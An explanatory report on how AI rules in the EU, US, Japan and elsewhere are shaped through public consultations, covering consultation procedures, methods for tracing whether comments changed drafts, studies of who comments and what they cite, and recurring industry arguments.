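# What public consultation records show about how AI rules get weakened or reshaped

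## What is a consultation record, and which AI rules have one?

In a public consultation, a government body announces a rule it is considering and invites written comments before it decides. Individuals, companies, trade associations, charities, universities and other public bodies submit comments. The consultation record consists of the drafts, the comments, the final text and usually an official summary or reply. Readers can compare these documents to see what a commenter asked for and whether the text later changed in that direction, but it is harder to tell whether the comment caused the change.

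The European Union, the United States and Japan have all consulted the public on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The records are of interest partly because regulators need technical knowledge that the companies they regulate often hold. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting worry that these companies may use their position to shape rules to their own benefit, at the public's expense. Political scientists call this regulatory capture. Much lobbying happens in private, and a consultation record is one of the few places where an outsider can look for traces of it.

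### The rules

The EU's main AI law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and for the models inside them. The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk ones, which are either safety parts of regulated products or intended for use in areas that the Act lists. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of those areas.

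A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products by other firms. The definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* requires "significant generality" and excludes models still in research or prototyping. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to models of that class. The European Commission's official Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a loss of control over a model that acts autonomously. The main test for this class, a crude one, is whether training the model took at least 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class if its impact is equivalent.

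In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems inside other products from 2 August 2028, according to a Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

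The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document that accompanies the Act and sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A second voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content and supports duties in the Act that have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

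The American material is more scattered. The federal record consists largely of open calls for views and the policy documents that followed, especially the 2025 AI Action Plan, along with some proposed rules. California has consulted on its own binding regulations, including its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making. Japan has relied mainly on guidelines and codes, such as the AI Guidelines for Business, which ask companies to cooperate but do not require it.

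### How each government consults

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, runs its open consultations through a website called Have Your Say. Its staff manual for these exercises, *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), separates feedback, in which people react freely to a document, from consultation in the stricter sense, in which officials ask specific questions. An initiative normally begins with a call for evidence, a three- or four-page paper that describes the problem and possible solutions. The call stays open for four weeks, or twelve if it comes with a questionnaire. After the Commission adopts a legislative proposal, the public has eight weeks to comment on the text. Officials then summarise the comments in a letter to the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and pass the law. The letter must not include the Commission's own opinion.

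Anyone may take part. The Commission publishes the contributions, named or anonymous as the respondent prefers, and removes abusive or off-topic ones. It doesn't have to reply to respondents individually, but it must publish a factual summary, normally within eight weeks of the close of a public consultation. A later synopsis report should explain how, and how far, the Commission took the views into account. That report covers the whole consultation exercise, so it may not explain why a particular sentence changed.

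In a targeted consultation, the department in charge picks the groups it wants to hear from. In the restricted form, only those it invites may answer, through a survey, a workshop or a focus group. The department should disclose its selection criteria and publish either the contributions or a narrative of them. The contributions are much more useful for tracing edits, because a narrative rarely preserves the wording a company asked for. An opinion piece in Euronews (2026) urged the Commission to publish factual summaries of all such activities, including minutes of its meetings with stakeholders.

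The Commission sets these standards for itself, and in April 2026 it loosened them. Its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) commits it to trying to consult the public only once on each initiative. The document also lets the Commission shorten the twelve-week period by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations on the same initiative, and sets out faster routes for urgent proposals. The Commission said it made these changes because stakeholders had complained of overlapping consultations and repeated requests for the same information. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objects that the new arrangement favours well-resourced groups, which can respond in any format and on any timetable. He also doubts that it meets the EU treaties' requirement of broad consultation, and points out that the Commission itself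 decides what counts as urgent. Fewer consultations also give outsiders fewer chances to see how a text is changing.

For the Code of Practice, the EU instead had independent experts write successive drafts, on which a large but closed group commented. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, issued a call for participants at the end of July 2024 (European AI Office, 2024). Model providers and other interested parties had until 25 August to sign up, and the office checked who was eligible. The European Commission reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the first online session. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the work took eleven months and went through four versions under 13 experts.

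The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone, according to the European Commission, along with spoken remarks and live poll responses from the working groups. Model providers and representatives of the member states also had their own separate workshops. The Commission said that the final Code should reflect the submissions while staying true to the Act, which is a looser standard than answering them. The drafts are public, but the comments are harder to find. Summaries of the first working-group meetings went to the participants, and outsiders depend largely on organisations that chose to post their own written submissions. The second code followed a similar pattern from October 2025, with two working groups and a separate consultation that the Commission had opened that September.

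In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies make binding federal rules, usually through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment in writing or at a hearing if one is held, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Most agencies post the proposals and comments on a public website, regulations.gov. Nearly all comments are published, but some have to be requested. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets (a docket is an agency's file on one consultation) and had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 of them.

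A request for information looks much the same to commenters, but the agency has not proposed a rule and does not have to propose one later. It asks open questions and can use or ignore the answers. The biggest AI example is the February 2025 request on the AI Action Plan, which invited views from academia, industry, state, local and tribal governments and anyone else interested. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses on its *Comments Received in Response to* page, after officials removed duplicates, irrelevant submissions, and proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material. The record has no initial draft to compare with the final plan, so a reader can match commenters' requests to the outcome but cannot see whether anything was cut or weakened.

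As written, Japan's procedure is the most useful of all for this kind of comparison. The Administrative Procedure Act, in the English version on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, requires a ministry planning an order to publish a concrete draft and take public comments for at least 30 days. The ministry must "sufficiently consider" the comments. When it issues the order, it must also publish the comments, the results of its consideration, any differences between the draft and the final text, and its reasons. Exceptions include urgent orders and minor changes, and a ministry with compelling reasons may shorten the 30 days.

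The Japanese record can be less complete than that. A ministry may publish a summary instead of the comments if it makes the originals available at its office or by other suitable means. *Corporate Law Reform and the Political Environment* reports that the Ministry of Justice stopped publishing individual results after an earlier study had used them, so nobody could repeat the analysis in the same way. The government's comment portal also carries calls for opinions that the Act does not require. Freyr Solutions' *Japan's Government Releases Feedback Results on Proposed Testing Method Revisions* describes one on chemical testing that drew a single opinion and led to no revision. This matters for AI because much of what Japan has issued is advice. A ministry that consults on advice voluntarily may publish a full reply, but it is not under the same legal duty to do so.

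### Safety, copyright and transparency provisions

AI rules impose many kinds of duties, and commenters often seek changes to some but not others. Three kinds of provisions recur often enough to compare across jurisdictions.

A safety provision is a duty meant to find, limit or report serious harm from a model or system. For example, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. A copyright provision concerns the use of protected works in training, or output that infringes someone's rights. For example, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A transparency provision is a duty to disclose how a model was made or that content is AI-generated, where the main purpose is to inform. For example, providers must give technical documentation to companies that build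 products on their models.

Incident reporting is the clearest case of a duty that serves two purposes. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. For AI systems, it defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident report gives the authorities information, as a transparency provision would, and lets them step in before the harm spreads or happens again.

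Such a duty belongs in the category that matches its main purpose. Incident reporting is mainly meant to limit harm, so it counts as a safety provision. Soder and Prović likewise describe it among the measures in the Code's safety chapter. By the same test, the public summary of training content that the Act requires is a transparency provision, even though copyright holders can use it to look for their own works. These classifications are judgements, and they affect the results. Counting incident reporting as a transparency provision would somewhat change the findings on which kind of provision survives consultation best.

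### Binding and advisory texts

A binding text creates duties that an authority can enforce, while an advisory text only recommends conduct. The AI Act, final US federal rules and Californian regulations are binding. The AI Action Plan sets priorities for the government and places no direct duty on developers. Japanese law is unusually explicit that official guidance to companies, unlike an order, depends on voluntary cooperation, and that officials may not treat a company worse for declining to follow it.

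The EU Code of Practice falls between the two. Providers do not have to sign it and may show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. But the AI Office may consider adherence when it monitors a company, and the Commission's guidance allows commitments under the Code to count in a provider's favour when the authorities set a fine. Soder and Prović expect providers that choose their own route to face closer scrutiny, so they think the Code will probably be the practical choice for most.

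The same edit can therefore matter much more in one text than in another. Suppose a draft says that a developer must have outside experts test a model before release, and the final version says that the developer should consider doing so. In the AI Act, that change would remove a duty backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In the Code, it would make the recommended way of complying less demanding, but the Act's duty to assess systemic risk would remain. In a Japanese guideline, it would soften advice that the developer was already free not to follow.

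## How can anyone tell that a comment changed a rule?

When a company asks a government to remove a duty from a draft rule and the final text omits it, the company's comment may be the reason. But officials also revise drafts because of legal advice, a change of minister, pressure from other departments or second thoughts. Researchers have three main ways to narrow down the explanations. They can compare what each group asked for with the final text (preference attainment), use dated documents to trace who changed position and when (process tracing), or look for commenters' phrases in the later text.

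### Preference attainment

A researcher takes one issue, such as how strict a testing duty should be, and places the draft, each group's request and the final text on a common scale. The researcher then measures how far each group's request is from the draft and from the final text. A group has gained if the final text is closer to its request than the draft was.

In an invented example, a ministry publishes a draft rule that scores 70 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100. Industry wants 20, campaigners want 90, and the final text scores 50. The rule's distance from industry's position fell from 50 points to 30, so industry got 40% of the change it asked for. Its distance from the campaigners' position rose from 20 points to 40. Someone who looked only at the final text would see similar distances, 30 and 40 points, and might call the result a compromise.

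Now suppose the ministry had already settled on 50 before it read any comments, because its lawyers had warned that a duty of 70 would exceed its powers. The calculation would still show industry gaining 20 points and campaigners losing 20, although the comments had no effect. The true effect of the comments is the difference between the final text and the text the ministry would have issued without them, and nobody can observe that second text.

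| Where the ministry would have ended up without comments | Final text | Industry's measured gain | Campaigners' measured loss | True effect of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 points weaker |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 points stricter |

In the last row, a new minister wanted to cut the duty to 30, and the campaigners' comments helped keep it at 50. Measured by preference attainment, the campaigners would still count as the losers.

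The method also depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide that a text scores 50, and on groups asking for what they actually want. If industry would be happy with 20 but asks for 0, its measured gain drops from 40% of its request to 29%, with no change in the rule. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, raises the possibility that groups decide whether to campaign based partly on how likely they think they are to win. If so, a campaign that precedes a success may have added little to it.

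### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher collects every version of the text and puts the documents in date order. The researcher finds the version in which a provision changed and checks who had asked for that change beforehand. The next step is to examine the reasons officials gave and any other event that could explain the timing, such as a court ruling or an election.

*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of activism in the United States, applies this logic to agency policies. If activists raise environmental justice after a draft omits it, and the final policy then addresses it, the study treats that sequence as possible evidence that their pressure mattered. Activists affected how some policies addressed the subject, but not others.

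Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. A comment sent in June did not cause a change made in May. In the invented example, a dated memo recording the decision to settle on 50 would show whether the ministry made it before the comments arrived. Without the memo, the comments would still appear to have influenced the change because they came before it. Comparing dates also requires at least two versions of the text, so it works for the EU Code of Practice but not for the US AI Action Plan.

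### Comparison of wording

To compare wording, a researcher splits the draft and the final text into provisions, pairs each provision with its counterpart, and searches the comments for words that appear only in the final version. An unusual phrase that only one company submitted is good evidence that officials used its comment. A phrase that also appears in a statute, a technical standard or forty other comments is much weaker evidence, because officials could have taken it from any of them.

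For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match claims in the comments to provisions in the rules. Where an agency had modified a proposed provision, it used the commenter's wording directly in 10.8% of the matched pairs they examined and addressed the substance of the comment in its own words in another 11.8%. Where it had added a new provision, the shares were 26% and 32%. Human annotators who checked a sample blind agreed with 80% of the "direct" labels. These shares cover only comments already matched to a changed provision, so they don't show how often agencies adopt comments overall.

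A search for shared words can also miss deletions, the changes that matter most in a study of weakened rules. A company that asks for a duty to be removed may get exactly what it wants without any of its wording appearing in the final text. The figures from Spangher and colleagues cover modified and added provisions, but their dataset also contains about 70,000 proposed provisions that agencies dropped.

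Automated comparison is unreliable even for the simpler task of counting changes. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey, 2026) compared 954 pairs of proposed and final US rules and found that only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and only about 2,050 came back in modified form. The software matched sentence structure, and Leahey warns that an agency can thoroughly rewrite a sentence and keep its substance. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used a looser measure of similarity on rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and classed just 1.6% of obligations as dropped. The samples differ, but the gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from the difference in method.

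Fan and Yao also tested their software against human judgement. They read 150 pairs of obligations without seeing the software's labels and decided whether each change was editorial or substantive. They agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the software's agreement with their final labels was only 0.14. The software had labelled many substantive changes as light editing. A change as small as replacing "and" with "or" can halve what a company has to do. Fan and Yao's corrections cut one group of "edited" obligations from 58 to 15.

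*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that identifies the topics in EU consultation submissions and ties each one to an exact quotation. Across 4,322 submissions about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, 99.1% of the quotations it extracted matched the original text. To tell whether a comment changed the rule, a researcher would still have to compare those quotations with successive drafts.

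### What studies of US rules have found

Most research on whether comments work comes from the United States and concerns rules unrelated to AI. The classic evidence for business influence comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Yackee and Yackee analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the business share of comments rose. Earlier studies had found little evidence of disproportionate business influence, as Tran and colleagues note in their review of the field. They add that large computational studies have found weak associations at best between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

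Sheer volume seems to achieve little. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. The campaigns took place during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned them in its replies but cited them less often than other comments. An earlier working paper from the project, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), reports a limited procedural response to campaigns and no substantive one. It is difficult to say whether the format or the sender is to blame. Campaign comments average only 223 words, and environmental groups sponsored 411 of the 691 campaigns counted by Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*

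An agency's citation of a comment is also an unreliable sign that the comment changed the rule. In *Hearing, not heeding*, Love (2026) tracked changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separately from the preambles in which agencies explain their decisions. Roughly two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response. They regularly cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court.

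Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found a similar pattern in rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for changes of substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to a change of policy. An agency may therefore write a long reply mainly because it expects a lawsuit.

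Fan and Yao's results show why a single match between a comment and a change is weak evidence of influence. They matched comments to 12,243 proposed obligations from a sample of 36 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. This gap may arise because contentious rulemakings attract more comments and undergo more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with five or more commenters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87. That interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no association.

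Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporter, and some obligations drew both. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of all the obligations, and most revisions were to the others. If an agency rewrites about half of its draft anyway, many requests will coincide with a change by chance. A better test is whether the provisions that companies complained about changed in the requested direction more often than neighbouring provisions that drew no complaints.

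### Influence and capture

Showing that a comment changed a rule would not prove regulatory capture. Carpenter (2013), cited by Tran and colleagues, argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture. A critic also has to show that the public lost something. For example, if a developer points out that a draft's definition of an AI system would cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the ministry narrows the definition, the text moves towards industry's position but the rule probably improves.

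It is just as easy to miss influence that did occur. A company that shaped the draft in private has no reason to ask for changes afterwards, so its preference attainment during the consultation will be zero. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) argues that interest groups often influence US rules before the proposal is published, sometimes by getting an item into it and sometimes by keeping one out.

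### What official summaries leave out

Where a government publishes a summary instead of the comments, all three methods depend on how well that summary reflects what people wrote. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) tested this on Canada's consultation about its national AI strategy, which drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used large language models to help sort the responses, with human review at several stages, and published summaries by topic.

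Mahajan analyzed responses on two topics, education and skills (2,496 usable responses in English) and safe AI and public trust (2,757). Many people had answered on both. Software converted each response, and each of the six sentences in the topic's official summary, into numbers that represent its meaning. A response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest summary sentence. Mahajan also repeatedly drew six responses at random and treated them as the summary. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower than these random draws. Style may account for part of the gap, since members of the public probably write more like one another than like a government department.

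Mahajan classed a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which was true of 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. Those totals are close to the 16% or so that would fall below that line in any bell-shaped distribution. But the excluded responses included 88.1% of a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and 78.6% of a group that criticised the way schools adopt technology. None of the responses about skills for the digital economy were excluded, and neither were most of those in one group sceptical about AI in education, which had an exclusion rate of only 0.7%. Still, a researcher who relied on the summaries would underestimate how much criticism there was, and might conclude that nobody had asked for something the government had in fact turned down.

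### Six labels for what happened to a provision

It helps to describe what happened to a provision before arguing about the cause. Six labels cover the possibilities. They are based on Fan and Yao's test for separating editorial from substantive changes, which is whether a regulated company would behave differently under the new text. The examples start from a draft that requires developers to have outside experts test every model before release.

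| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The wording may differ, but companies must do the same things by the same date | "Every model" becomes "each model" |
| Narrowed | The duty remains but covers fewer companies, systems or situations, or demands less work | Only the largest models need outside testing |
| Made optional | A requirement becomes a recommendation or a choice | Developers "should consider" outside testing |
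| Delayed | The duty is the same but applies later | Testing begins two years later than planned |
| Dropped | No equivalent duty remains anywhere in the text | The testing requirement disappears |
| Strengthened | The duty covers more, demands more or applies sooner, or a new duty appears | Developers must also publish the test results |

Drafters often move provisions around, so a duty counts as "dropped" only if it is missing from the other articles and annexes too. A duty that changes in two ways gets two labels, such as "narrowed" and "delayed". In a voluntary text, the labels follow the text's own terms, so a firm commitment in the EU Code of Practice counts as "made optional" if it becomes a suggestion. When a government has published no draft, a label makes sense only if an earlier law or policy contained the provision.

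## Who comments on AI rules, and what evidence do they bring?

Individuals sent more than 90% of the comments on the US AI Action Plan. In an EU consultation on the AI Act, citizens sent fewer than 6% and industry sent almost half. These shares depend heavily on how a government asks for comments and which comments researchers exclude from their counts.

### Who responds

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used AI to sort the Action Plan record. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), it attributed 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, about 93%, to individuals. About 95% of these concerned copyright, and many dealt with AI's effects on artists. Around 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

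IFP also identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 were about infrastructure such as power supply and data centres, and 605 about gathering evidence on the risks of AI. The developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid the subjects of risk evidence, ethics and civil rights.

The EU consultation covered the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring. It drew nearly 400 replies, according to Malta's data protection authority in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025). The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) analysed them for the AI Office in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) and found that industry sent 47.2%, made up of providers of AI systems (15.1%), organisations that deploy them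 (11.2%) and other industry bodies (20.9%). Civil society organisations sent 14.1%, academics 10.7%, public authorities 8.09% and citizens 5.74%. CEPS warned that the replies may not fully represent the people AI affects most.

Germany had 72 respondents, Belgium 58 and France 39, while five member states had none. Many European trade associations have offices in Brussels, which may explain why Belgium ranks so high. About 18% of respondents answered on behalf of other organisations, so the number of replies doesn't show how many organisations were represented.

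The EU questionnaire had 88 questions, many about legal definitions. People paid to follow AI policy are much more likely to finish such a form than an illustrator worried about losing work.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three other consultations. In the American one, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked about models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. NTIA counted 332 comments, or 326 after removing duplicates. Its earlier request on AI accountability had drawn about 1,400, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*.

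| Consultation | Comments counted | From individuals | From companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | 10,068 | 93% | Under 8% |
| US open model weights | 326 | 74% | 12% |
| Australia, responsible AI | 447 | 36% | 30% |
| EU, AI definition and prohibited practices | Nearly 400 | 6% | 47% |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 73 | 1% | 25% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. The industry figure for the Action Plan is an upper limit, because it includes organisations of every kind. Colombia's form asked people about their sector, so an academic writing in a personal capacity probably counted under academia, which supplied 57.5% of the responses.

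Australia received 510 submissions and published 447. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* put the share from people writing in a personal capacity at about 20%, well below Aaronson and Moreno's 36%. The two counts must have defined an individual differently, because even if none of the unpublished submissions came from individuals, the 161 that Aaronson and Moreno counted would still be 32% of all 510.

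### What evidence commenters cite

One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can match or check. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments on AI from 40 dockets at 10 US federal agencies. Each docket led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. After filtering, the researchers kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. In one of their statistical models, these comments come from only 26 dockets, so the other 14 apparently had none left.

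The researchers gave a language model the text of each comment and some worked examples, and told it to extract every sentence with a hyperlink, footnote or reference, together with the source. In a test on 101 comments they had annotated by hand, the model found 90% of the citing sentences, and 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. It was a little less accurate on links and footnotes. Merely mentioning a law did not count as a citation, so a company could discuss EU privacy law at length and be recorded as citing nothing.

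Of the 26,540 citations in the final dataset, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, and the rest to government material and legal sources. Tran and colleagues compared the groups, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and dockets.

| Commenter | Citations per comment, relative to a business comment of the same length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
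| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

Businesses cited less than every group except individuals. The differences among the top four groups were not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the business rate. Since trade associations usually speak for companies, Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations.

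These results are evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with research, but they don't show that companies supply less information. A developer's advantage comes largely from information it doesn't need to cite, such as its costs, unpublished test results and knowledge of how its own models work. An agency could learn more from an engineer's explanation of why a testing duty is unworkable than from twenty footnotes, though the explanation would be harder for anyone else to check.

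Commenters in every group commonly cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% did so at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Any risk of commenters filling the record with their own research therefore comes from a few prolific organisations, not from industry as a whole.

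Of the research papers that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Tran and colleagues write at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures support only the narrower claim that businesses' self-cited papers were more often preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64.1% of the self-cited papers for businesses and 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Across all citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints.

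The study's most important limit is that it does not measure influence. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test against. They also did not examine why commenters cited a source or what the cited websites contained. A link to a company's blog post and a link to a detailed technical report could both count as websites.

### What short comments and form letters add

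Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments for being shorter than two pages and removed duplicates from mass campaigns. Both choices are reasonable for this kind of study, because duplicates add no new citations and earlier research had found that very short comments rarely contain much substance.

Excluding short comments changes which group of commenters is largest. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments, about 61% of the original 13,698. Among the 2,664 that remained, businesses were the largest group, with 709.

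The mix of subjects also depends on whose submissions are counted. If IFP's percentages are right, individuals writing about copyright sent nearly 90% of the Action Plan submissions. Among the organisations' recommendations, data and intellectual property was only one of 20 topics. A researcher comparing how copyright and safety requests fared would get a very different idea of public demand from the full set of submissions than from the organisations' recommendations alone.

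Researchers also disagree about which comments have substance. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short and non-substantive. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the same record and discarded only 485 submissions, about 5%, as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that just asked for data centres in Utah. They kept 463 responses that made no detailed recommendations but strongly opposed the direction of AI development, often on the grounds that it relied on stolen creative work. Such responses are of little use to an official drafting a clause, but they do show what the commenters want.

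Carvão and colleagues assigned 16 submissions to "Big Tech", 249 to "Small Tech" and 9,318 to "Civil Society". The last group includes individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo, so its total is not a count of submissions from charities.

Removing near-duplicates can also hide differences between people. Tran and colleagues give the example of two letters opposing special copyright exceptions for AI companies. One came from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small animation business, but the rest of the text was almost the same. The argument is the same, but the letters show that both a worker and an employer felt threatened.

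The European record also has many short comments. Bertaglia and colleagues found that 94.1% of responses to the Digital Fairness Act consultation were short texts typed into a web form. When they analyzed all the responses, their software found concerns outside the seven topics it had been given, including age verification and the ownership of digital goods. A study limited to attached documents might have missed some of these concerns.

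*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise in which US agencies would count form letters as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not treat each one as independent technical evidence. Under this approach, 5,000 copies of a letter would show that a concern is widespread, but they wouldn't make the letter's argument any stronger.

### Do governments respond to citizens?

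Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments they studied was truly responsive to citizens or changed its policies because of the comments. They looked at how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it provided and whether it showed that it had used the feedback. Fewer than 1% of the population took part in each country, but that is normal for a written consultation. The more serious criticism is that the governments ignored the people who did reply.

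Colombia's consultation fits the charge best. The science ministry released a draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, took comments for nine days and published the final version six days later. It told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and included the relevant ones. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes. They do not report a line-by-line comparison, so they may have missed smaller edits.

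The American case is less clear. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gave no details of the public response. NTIA wrote in the report that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback", meaning the comments and its other outreach. The chapter *An Approach to Analysis of Marginal Risks and Benefits* does describe commenters' general views on marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. The head of NTIA said in March 2024, while the consultation was open, that the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk, so the idea may not have come from the comments. Still, the chapter is some evidence that officials were reading them.

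Most commenters supported open models, and NTIA's conclusion was close to what they wanted. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open models at the time. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had argued for protecting open models, said the comment process had informed the report, but the group had reason to praise the process because it had got much of what it asked for.

The wider public may have disagreed with the commenters. Aaronson cites a 2023 poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported making powerful AI models open-source and 47% opposed it. NTIA could have listened carefully to commenters and still gone against public opinion, so studying how a government responds to comments is a poor way to judge whether it responds to its citizens.

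Australia is the best counterexample to the claim. By Aaronson and Moreno's own account, the government answered specific submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group after commenters had called for specialised oversight. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the responsible minister, Husic, said the consultation had made clear that Australians wanted stronger protections. The law firm Mallesons reports in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* that the government concluded existing laws were inadequate and that it would seek to regulate instead of relying only on voluntary commitments. This counts as a response to the consultation, although a promise to regulate is much weaker than a rule.

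Even the Australian record is incomplete. Some submissions were confidential, and the Australian Government also heard from 345 people at a virtual town hall and more than 200 at roundtables. It did not publish a list of attendees, so outsiders cannot compare what those people asked for with what the government did.

Of the three governments, only Colombia's published a draft of its policy before asking for comments. The other two had no earlier text to compare with the outcome, so Aaronson and Moreno could judge how well officials explained their use of the comments but not whether the comments changed anything. Officials' explanations are not enough to establish that, because an agency can adopt a suggestion without mentioning it or cite a comment it rejected.

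California provided a fuller account in 2025, when a working group advising on the most advanced AI models published a draft report and invited feedback. It received over 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. But the group did not attribute the comments, so readers cannot tell from the summary who asked for a particular change.

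## Which industry arguments recur?

Companies and their trade associations make much the same eight arguments about AI rules in Brussels, Washington and Tokyo. They say that rules slow innovation, that existing law is enough, that duties should fall on those who use a model rather than its developer, and that definitions are too broad. They also warn about trade secrets and security, prefer voluntary or international standards, seek exemptions for small firms and open-source developers, and ask for more time or evidence. Some of these arguments identify real faults in a draft, while others would apply to almost any rule.

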